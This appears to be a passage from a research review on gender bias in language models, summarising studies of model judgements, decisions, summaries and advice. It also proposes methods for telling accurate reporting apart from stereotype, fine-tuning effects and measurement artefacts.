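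The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher reads the model's answer. For Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, the harassment gap was 1.69 points when Havinga averaged over the probabilities of all seven ratings. It was 4.5 points when he took only the most probable rating each time, as software that acts on the top answer would.

### Guessing who wrote a sentence

Fulgu and Capraro also ran the test in reverse, as did Bolzoni and Capraro, by asking the model to supply the gender instead of stating it in the prompt. They showed models sentences from 20 matched pairs, written in a child's spelling, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. In one pair, the first sentence was about a favourite doll and the second about a Superman figure. Three of the pairs did state the gender outright.

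An index measures how far the answers depart from the stereotype. It is 0 if the model always gives the doll to a girl and Superman to a boy, and 1 if it always does the opposite.

| Model | "Masculine" sentences | "Feminine" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
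| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The three older GPT models often made a child who likes football a girl, but hardly ever made a child who likes dolls a boy. In 9 runs out of 10, GPT-3.5 gave a girl's name to a child who had drawn a self-portrait of a boy, and in 5 of those runs it cited diversity when the researchers asked why. Bolzoni and Capraro found no clear asymmetry in GPT-5.5. Among the other models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 show the same asymmetry as the older GPT models, though Claude's result is no longer significant without the three pairs that state the gender. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen show the opposite asymmetry, and the remaining four show no clear difference.

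Neither study measured which children actually write such sentences, so the index can't show which models are accurate. Girls may well play with Superman more often than boys play with dolls, or the reverse, but both can't be true, and the models' asymmetries differ in direction. At least some of these asymmetries therefore come from how companies build their models, not from facts about children.

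The prompt also has a large effect here. Havinga wrote eight sentences with no gender cue. When two of the decision models had to choose between girl, boy and non-binary, they answered "girl" more than 80% of the time. When he added "can't tell" as an option, one model chose it for every sentence and the other chose it in 79% of its answers.

### Blame for the same conduct

The same pattern appears when people ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly towards a partner or a colleague. These questions are much more common than ones about torture and the apocalypse.

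Bajaj and colleagues collected 908 short stories in two versions, one with a man as the main character and one with a woman, and asked ten models whether the character had acted morally. The verdicts differed in 6% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the model, and most of the differences favoured the woman. GPT-4 Turbo gave different verdicts on 161 pairs and favoured the woman in 137 of them.

The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than the percentages. Bajaj and colleagues started with about 166,000 scenarios and used an older GPT model to select those where its own verdict seemed to depend on gender. The 908 scenarios are therefore the ones most likely to show a gap, especially in GPT models, and the three GPT models did have the highest rates.

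Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, built their 1,298 scenarios without that kind of selection. Several models wrote descriptions of bad behaviour with placeholders for the people, other models checked them for hidden gender cues, and the researchers then filled in the genders. In one scenario, the narrator runs a beekeeping business with a partner, spends the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar on a market stand, and asks whether that was reasonable. Half the prompts begin "I am a man" and half "I am a woman".

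Ten models answered, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored all the replies. In conflicts between couples, replies to men were on average 23 percentage points more likely to put the whole blame on the user, and they treated the behaviour as 0.40 points more serious on a five-point scale. Replies to women devoted more space to empathy. GPT-5.4 placed full blame on 90% of the men and 68% of the women, and ByteDance's Doubao did so for 77% of the men and 39% of the women. Three human readers who did not know the user's gender compared 200 pairs of replies and mostly agreed with Gemini about which was harsher.

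If the replies to men were harsher because men's greater strength suggests worse injuries, the gap should be much wider for violence than for misspent sugar money. As a rough check, the table shows how much harsher the replies to men were in each kind of conflict.

| Conflict between partners | Extra seriousness (points out of 5) | Extra full blame (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violence | 0.49 | 19 |
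| Invasion of privacy | 0.43 | 26 |
| Control of money | 0.39 | 21 |
| Sabotaging a career | 0.39 | 23 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.34 | 23 |

Violence has the largest gap in seriousness, so physical strength may account for about 0.1 of the 0.49, but violence also has the smallest gap in blame. Most of the pattern must come from something that applies equally to reading a partner's messages.

Gender may also suggest other facts that the prompt leaves out. A man who takes over the household money may be more likely than a woman who does the same to control his partner in other ways, or his partner may be less able to leave. Si and colleagues did not add those facts to the prompts, but they did vary how bad the behaviour was, and the gaps narrowed without disappearing as it got worse. That fits the idea that gender affects the output less when the facts are clearer. It could also be a ceiling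 effect, since a model that already assigns full blame to nearly every man can't assign more for worse behaviour.

A second set of scenarios covers disputes outside relationships, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. In these, the gap in full blame fell to about 6 points and the gap in seriousness nearly vanished. Besides the setting, the two sets differ in what the gender swap changes. In the relationship scenarios, a male user always has a girlfriend and a female user a boyfriend, so swapping the user's gender also swaps the victim's. In the other disputes, the other person has no stated gender. Much of what looks like harsher treatment of men may therefore be more protective treatment of their girlfriends. Rerunning the relationship scenarios with same-sex partners, or without stating the partner's gender, would help to separate the two.

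In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 single sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard," in 26 ways each. They then had nine models label all 14,850 sentences fair or unfair. The models labeled sentences about non-binary people "fair" most often, followed by those about women and then those about men. Changing the subject from women to men lowered the share of "fair" verdicts in every model, by 2 percentage points in the smallest DeepSeek model and 14 in Google's Gemma 2.

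Part of this may come from the wording. To mark gender in sentences with "I" or "you", the researchers inserted phrases such as "as a man". Someone who says "I, as a man, deserve a raise" seems to be giving his gender as a reason for the raise, which is fair to object to. Versions that only change "he" to "she" avoid this problem, but the overall figures combine both kinds of sentence.

The study can measure the accuracy of the models' verdicts because the original sentences come with correct labels. In six of the nine models, verdicts were significantly less accurate for non-binary people than for women, by 3 to 9 percentage points. So the extra leniency towards non-binary people was mostly a mistake according to the dataset's labels, and can't be defended as sensitivity to something not stated in the sentence.

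### What people do with the same swap

People also show gender bias. Bolzoni and Capraro summarise 2016 experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one person to their death saves several others. In a separate task, participants gave women milder punishments. FeldmanHall and colleagues called this "moral chivalry". In a 2017 study, Capraro and Sippel found no such effect when they varied the gender of the person making the decision instead of the victim's.

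So the models' tendency to avoid harming women resembles a real partiality in the people judging. It isn't evidence that women suffer more from the same treatment, or that a man's life is worth less. A model that matched these experiments perfectly would have copied that partiality, just as a model can copy how employers treat names without learning anything about the applicants. Havinga holds that the acceptability of harming someone shouldn't depend on gender, so a model can match most people's judgments and still be biased. He says this is a moral position that data can't settle.

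Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2025 study of 19 models on dilemmas about whom to save, in which the models furthest from human preferences protected female characters more strongly than people do. The nuclear questions have no human figure on the same scale, so we can't tell how GPT-5.5's 5-point gap for abuse compares in size with the human gap.

The cleanest way to compare people and models would be to give them the same texts. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, using six short profiles of employees at a start-up. The profiles describe traits such as how warm each employee is and how they handle conflict. Fourteen models and 198 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to spend time with each employee. A second version of the profiles switched every employee's gender, so Dominic, for example, became Dominique.

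Swapping the genders did not significantly change the scores given by people or models. The models' average was 4.22 for the original set and 4.21 for the swapped one. People and models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order, though the models scored likeable employees higher and unpleasant ones lower than people did.

This comparison could not have detected a general preference for women or for men, because three of the six employees are women in both the original and the swapped set. If every rater added half a point for being a woman, both averages would rise by a quarter of a point and the difference between them would still be zero. Detecting such a preference would require comparing all the ratings of women with all the ratings of men.

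A smaller test in the same study changed only the pronouns in the profile of one employee, Alex Wilson. The models' average ratings were 5.39 for "he", 5.28 for "she" and 5.32 for "they", differences small enough to be chance. However, the test used a single profile and no human raters, and Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that either the models or people are free of gender bias.

### Decisions, summaries and advice

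Havinga also gave the six decision models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or a transplant. He varied the person's age, race and gender, which produced 3,150 pairs that differ only in whether the person is a woman or a man. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher chance of the favourable answer, but the average advantage was no more than 1.5 percentage points in any model.

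Depending on the model, swapping the gender changed the final decision in 34 to 110 of the 3,150 pairs, or 1% to 3.5%. Some of Jev's changes are noise, because its answers vary slightly when the same request is repeated. When Havinga repeated all 9,450 of his requests to Jev word for word, 135 decisions changed. At that rate, about 45 of 3,150 pairs would disagree even if gender had no effect. The other five models give identical answers to identical requests, so the swap caused all of their changed decisions. These gaps are far smaller than the ones for torture and harassment, which is a reason not to predict a model's everyday decisions from its answers to dramatic questions.

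Gender should affect a summary even less, because the source text already contains everything the summary needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a version of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference on any measure, but Google's Gemma said more about physical and mental health and used blunter language when summarising men's records. Its summaries of women were more euphemistic and sometimes left needs out.

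Women and men in care may well have different needs on average, but that doesn't justify the difference in the summaries, because these records listed the same needs and the task was to report them. Rickman points out that councils award care according to need, so a social worker who reads only the summary might offer a woman less help than a man with an identical record. The study didn't measure care decisions, so whether this happens is unknown. Llama 3's result shows that a model can summarize the records without this difference.

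Advice on pay favours men, unlike most of the moral judgements. In the job negotiations that Born and colleagues studied, all four models suggested higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 (Llama 3.3) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They also proposed a wider bargaining range for men.

The advice on what else to ask for also differed. The odds of ranking remote work higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the odds of ranking stock options higher were 0.6 times as great. In an earlier round with open-ended questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of working with clients were in advice to men.

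For these other terms, a defender can point to preferences that the prompts left out. If more women than men want parental leave, putting it higher on a woman's list could be a reasonable guess. Born and colleagues gave no information about family or preferences, so their experiment can't rule out this explanation. Adding a sentence saying that the candidate has no children and cares most about pay would test it. The explanation is weaker for salary, since the candidates had the same qualifications and were seeking the same job.

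Models also change their tone depending on the recipient's gender. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models to write persuasive messages to a male or female recipient, such as a request for a coworker to swap lunch shifts. Messages to women were warmer, more polite and more emotional, while those to men were more direct and relied more on reasons. When Llama 3.3 was asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language, its message to a brother offered career benefits and its message to a sister offered quality time together.

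Every model showed the pattern. Pauli and colleagues did not test whether women find the warmer messages more convincing, so a defender of the models could again argue that the messages suit their audience. People also seldom write "my female coworker" unless they think gender matters, so the word "female" in a prompt may lead a model to tailor its message.

Sometimes a model's output depends on a person's writing style but not their gender. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one more common among women and one more common among men. The replies to the "male" style were less plain and more formal, and an AI judge usually rated them as more authoritative and competent, Van Koevering said in Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*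 (2026).

Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were only matching the user's style by measuring how well the complexity of a request predicts the complexity of the reply. It never accounted for more than about a third of the variation, so copying probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the replies may also differ because the requests do. In the paper's example, one user asks for an email and the other says "Let's compose an email together". The second reply opens with a friendly sentence to the user before the email, which makes the whole reply less formal even if the email itself is just as formal.

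The researchers also changed only the gender, by signing the requests with a man's or a woman's name, and this had virtually no effect. A man who writes "maybe" and "I think" can therefore expect the plainer email too, although women will get it more often because they hedge more often.

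## What evidence would separate the explanations

A gender gap in a model's output has at least four possible explanations. The output may accurately reflect a real difference between groups, or it may repeat a stereotype from the training text. Fine-tuning may have created the gap or changed its size. The gap may also be a *measurement artefact*, caused by how researchers worded the question or scored the answers. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

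| | Accurate report | Stereotype from text | Fine-tuning | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Matches the measured difference on each trait | Matches what people believe, even where they are wrong | Shifts in whatever direction the training rewards | Changes with the unit, answer scale or scoring rule |
| Spread of answers | Women and men overlap as much as real people do | Women resemble one another too closely, and so do men | Changes during fine-tuning | *d* changes while the gap in points stays the same |
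| Language | Follows the country that the question is about | Follows the texts the model learned from, often English ones | Differs between languages with more and less fine-tuning | Changes with the translation of single questions |
| Prompt wording | Survives rewording, and shrinks as the prompt adds facts about the person | Survives rewording, and shrinks too little as the prompt adds facts | Changes when the prompt resembles a test for bias | Appears or disappears with small changes |
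| Training stage | Present before fine-tuning | Present before fine-tuning | Appears or changes during fine-tuning | Depends on the prompt format at each stage |

Accurate reports and absorbed stereotypes are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because models learn both from text. They are easiest to distinguish on traits where people's beliefs about gender differences are wrong. The spread of a model's answers is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because models' answers also vary too little on questions unrelated to gender.

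The explanations can also combine, so a good study would estimate how much each one contributes.

### Testing facts against beliefs

The study starts with a long list of traits. For each trait, researchers need the measured difference between women and men, and the difference that the public believes in. They then measure the model's gap on the same traits and fit a regression, which estimates how closely the gap follows each of the two when the other stays fixed:

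$$M_j = a + bR_j + cB_j + e_j$$

Here *M* is the model's gap on trait *j*, *R* is the measured difference, *B* is the believed difference and *e* is whatever remains unexplained. The constant *a* captures any shift common to all the gaps. If all the gaps are in the same units, a model that reproduces the measured differences should have *b* near 1 and *c* near 0, while one that reproduces the believed differences should have *b* near 0 and *c* near 1. The regression quantifies the prediction by Niszczota and colleagues that models relying on stereotypes will be more accurate where the stereotypes are accurate.

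The difficulty is that beliefs about gender are often roughly right. When two predictors correlate at *r*, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

When belief and reality are correlated at .77, a study needs about 2.5 times as many traits to be as precise as it would be if they were unrelated, or about 98 traits instead of 40. If researchers chose traits on which the correlation was only .3, they would need 44. The best traits to study are therefore those where belief and reality differ, such as the ages of working women and men.

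In the invented example below, positive numbers mean that women score higher. The believed gender differences match the real ones on the first four traits but not on the last four.

| Trait | Measured difference | Believed difference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
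| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The two models are equally accurate by the usual standards, since both correlate with the measured differences at about .75 and are off by 0.2 on average. They differ on the four traits where belief is wrong. Model A is right on all four, while Model B's answers match the belief every time. In the regression, Model A has a weight of 1 on fact and 0 on belief, and Model B has the opposite. A researcher who tested only traits 1 to 4 would have concluded that only Model B was perfectly accurate.

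Errors in the human data can make an accurate model look partly stereotyped, because beliefs contain information about the true differences that the faulty measurements lack. Suppose a model reports the true differences perfectly, beliefs correlate with those differences at .77 and vary just as much, and a fifth of the variation in the measured differences is error. Even with unlimited traits, the regression would give the measured differences a weight of 0.62 and beliefs a weight of 0.29. The study therefore needs large human samples or a statistical correction for measurement error.

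If researchers choose traits for which people's beliefs about a gender difference seem not to match the real difference, some of those mismatches will be due to chance. The researchers should then measure both the belief and the real difference again in new samples.

### Asking people and models the same questions

People and models should answer the same questionnaire in the same form. Researchers can ask people to describe themselves and compare the results with a model's answers under persona prompts. These self-descriptions measure the difference between groups as far as self-reports can be trusted, so they should be checked against tests or observed behaviour where possible. To measure the difference people believe exists, researchers can also ask them to rate a stranger, such as Candidate A, and compare those ratings with the model's.

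The researchers should compare the model's gender gap with the gap among real people in raw points, and then compare the full distributions of answers for women and for men. A small average error can hide a large error in the gender gap. If a model rates every woman 2 points too high on the anxiety scale and every man 2 points too low, its average error across equal numbers of women and men is zero, but its gap is 4 points too wide.

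Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make the general point that small errors can badly distort a comparison if they are related to what is being compared. In a simulation they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

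Each language needs a local baseline, but researchers also have to vary language and country separately. They could ask about both Koreans and Americans in both Korean and English. If a model's gender gap reflects real differences, it should depend on the country. If it depends on the language instead, the cause is more likely to be the text or fine-tuning in that language, or the translation. Choi and colleagues could not rule out that developers fine-tune American models mostly in English and that the effects don't carry over to other languages. Repeating the test before and after fine-tuning in each language would help settle that.

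Tests should also vary the wording of the prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) tested how much the measured bias depends on drawing attention to gender and on adding instructions. Drawing attention to gender mattered more in most models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A gap that appears only when the prompt makes gender conspicuous may still matter to users who write that way, but it provides little evidence about how the model treats everyone else.

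Researchers can rule out some artefacts by reading the model's probabilities directly. *Guilt by Association* (2026) did this with base models and found gender associations in the probabilities for the first piece of text the models would produce. So the software that picks words from those probabilities can't have created the associations, although the wording of the prompt could have.

The study should then add facts about the person to the prompt, one at a time. Suppose women in the human sample score 4 points higher on anxiety than men overall, 2 points higher than men with the same job, and 1 point higher than men with the same job and medical history. As the prompt adds job and then medical history, the gap in an accurate model's answers should shrink from 4 points to 2 and then to 1. If it stays at 4, the model is giving gender too much weight once it has better information. If the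 prompt includes the person's own score on the scale and asks the model to report it, there should be no gap.

### Using human data the model has not read

A model trained on a study can repeat its findings without predicting anything new. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a model's accuracy on one set of scenarios will carry over to others if its training data included some of the scenarios. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios.

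In that study, by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions of how experiments would affect people correlated with the real effects at .85, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that could not have been in the model's training data. But GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how the effects differed between groups, such as women and men. Hullman and colleagues also cite a comparison in which the share of effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. Good predictions about people in general are therefore weak evidence that a model gets gender differences right.

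The safest solution is to collect new human data and test the model before publishing the data. With an open model, researchers can also search the training text for the questions and results. Hullman and colleagues also describe listing every scenario of interest and testing a random sample. This gives a fair estimate for the whole list even if the model has memorised parts of it, but not for anything outside the list.

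For gender, it would be useful to include both well-known differences and newly measured ones. Suppose the regression gives real differences a large weight on traits that meta-analyses cover, but almost none on traits that nobody had measured before. The model would then be repeating published research, which is useful to someone asking about a well-studied trait but gives no reason to trust the model about other traits.

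### The same model before and after fine-tuning

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers need to test one model at several stages. Si and colleagues, who found that models blame men more than women for the same behaviour, tested three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table shows how often each version fully blamed the user in conflicts within couples. The last column gives the odds of full blame for a man divided by the odds for a woman.

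| Version | Men | Women | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3% | 11.8% | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned to follow instructions | 48.9% | 23.3% | 25.6 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned to reason before answering | 71.5% | 33.1% | 38.4 | 5.1 |

The base model has a smaller gap than the fine-tuned versions, in the same direction, which suggests that fine-tuning enlarged an existing difference. The fine-tuned versions also blame everyone more often, which leaves more room for a gap in percentage points. But the odds ratio rises too, so the increase in blame doesn't fully explain the larger gap. The base model has little training in answering questions, however, so some of its replies may have given no clear verdict.

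In disputes outside relationships, the gap in full blame did not grow in the same way. It was 9.9 points in the base model, 12.9 in the version that follows instructions and 6.7 in the one that reasons first. If fine-tuning had taught Qwen to be harsher on men in general, the gap should have grown in these disputes too. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model something about couples, such as to treat a girlfriend more readily as a victim.

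Other comparisons suggest that fine-tuning changes the overall level more than the ranking. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured the expertise in responses to prompts that combined a demographic group with an occupation. Fine-tuning generally raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the groups. Similarly, in the occupation studies, fine-tuning added women to nearly every job but left carpenters mostly male. But in *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how models associate gender with places, Llama 3 8B strongly favoured men for every public space before fine-tuning and switched to women for some of them afterwards.

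Comparing the stages shows when a gap changes, but researchers also have to look at the fine-tuning data to find out why. Thaler and colleagues examined this data for the first OLMo model. The example answers used in its fine-tuning associated occupations with male words 61% of the time and female words 39%. This was more balanced than the original training text, which could explain why women became more common in the output, but not why they became a majority in most occupations. A model that copied the 61–39 split would still write mostly about men.

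A possible explanation is the next stage of fine-tuning, which used pairs of answers, one that the model should prefer and one that it should reject. Male words outnumbered female ones in both, but the imbalance averaged 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference increased the share of women. Training on pairs rewards a model for moving away from the rejected answer, so it can push the model past the balance in either set, even if nobody intended to add women.

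Gadhia and colleagues searched OLMo 3's example answers for the source of a similar shift and did not find it, but they did not examine the model's preference pairs. Checking those pairs would be an obvious next step. Another would be to give every version of the model the same unfinished sentences, so that the effect of a different prompt isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

### Changing the training text

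A model's gender gap may resemble the gap in its training text without being caused by it. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems, which must choose a masculine or feminine form for many words. Their training data favoured masculine forms overall, but none of the systems closely followed the balance of masculine and feminine forms for each word, so something other than simple copying must have influenced their choices.

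A bias is also hard to trace to particular sentences. According to *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), researchers can occasionally link a biased answer to one training example, but for most biased prompts no single example stands out. The cause is more likely spread across many examples, so deleting a few offensive sentences would probably change very little.

The strongest test is to alter the text and train the model again. Researchers could choose half of the occupations at random, rewrite the sentences about them so that women and men appear equally often, and train several copies of a small model on the altered text. If the model's gender gap shrinks for those occupations and not for the others, the text caused at least part of it. If the gap shrinks for all occupations, the model has generalised from the altered ones to the rest.

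The same design works for fine-tuning. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on preference pairs that differ only in how often women appear in the preferred answers. Training large models this way would be expensive, and small models may not behave like large ones. But a small experiment that deliberately changes the suspected cause would be more convincing than another comparison between finished commercial models.

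### Why the analysis needs fixing in advance

All of these steps leave researchers with choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter when models stand in for human respondents. In the first of two studies, Cummins simulated 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins varied the model, how much detail the prompt included about each person, and whether the questions came together or separately. Cummins also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or for some models the amount of reasoning. This produced 252 combinations, and a researcher could have defended almost any of them.

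Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .26 among the real people, while the correlation among the simulated ones ranged from −.40 to .78. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave .24. When only the temperature changed, the correlation was .17 at 0, .00 at 0.5 and −.18 at 1.5.

Part of the disagreement with the human figure could be chance, because 85 people are a small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by .24. The simulated samples were off by a similar amount, .26. But random variation in the models' answers is unlikely to explain the wide range of results, since the combinations with a temperature of 0 covered the same range.

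The second study re-examined well-known work by Argyle and colleagues, in which the associations between simulated Americans' survey answers had a correlation of .72 with those between real people's answers. Cummins tried 66 combinations on 500 of the survey's respondents. The 53 that gave usable results produced correlations from .23 to .84, so researchers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the method worked.

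Neither study measured gender gaps, but similar choices can also affect them. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories, mentioning that a worker had a university degree doubled the odds that the character was a woman. Raising the temperature by one standard deviation of the settings they tried cut the odds by 29%. Prompt type and sampling settings mattered less in Thaler and colleagues' study, where they explained under 3% of the variation in women's share. That figure may be low partly because the 220 occupations differed so much.

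A researcher who tries many combinations of traits, human baselines, prompts, settings and units but reports only one can reach almost any conclusion, even without meaning to mislead. *Preregistration* guards against this by having researchers publish these choices before they see the results, along with the findings that would count against each explanation. This matters more for models than for people because models are so easy to rerun. It matters particularly for gender because researchers can often choose between several respectable baselines, as they can for moral authority.

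Cummins also recommends reporting the results of every reasonable combination, and using one part of the human data to choose a combination and the rest to test it. The second precaution works only if the sample is large enough. In the first study, the best combination gave a correlation of .169 in one half of the sample, close to the human correlation of .165, but −.02 in the other half, where the human correlation was .357. In the second study, which had 500 people, the chosen combination's agreement with the human data fell only from .88 to .80.

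### When a true difference may be used

If the study found that a model gives fact a weight of 1 and belief a weight of 0 in every language and wording, that would show that the model reports gender differences accurately, but not whether a company may use those differences.

A clinic and an employer could use the same correct figure showing that anxiety is more common among women than men. If the clinic used it to invite more women than men to a free check-up, some people might get an unnecessary letter. An employer who used it to turn women down for a stressful job could wrongly deprive someone of a living. Researchers can measure how often each mistake happens, whom it affects, and whether a short conversation with the person would have prevented it.

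Two people could accept every number in the study and still disagree about how many unnecessary letters are worth sending to avoid one missed diagnosis. They could also disagree about whether a woman is entitled to an assessment based on her own record when that makes the employer's predictions slightly worse.
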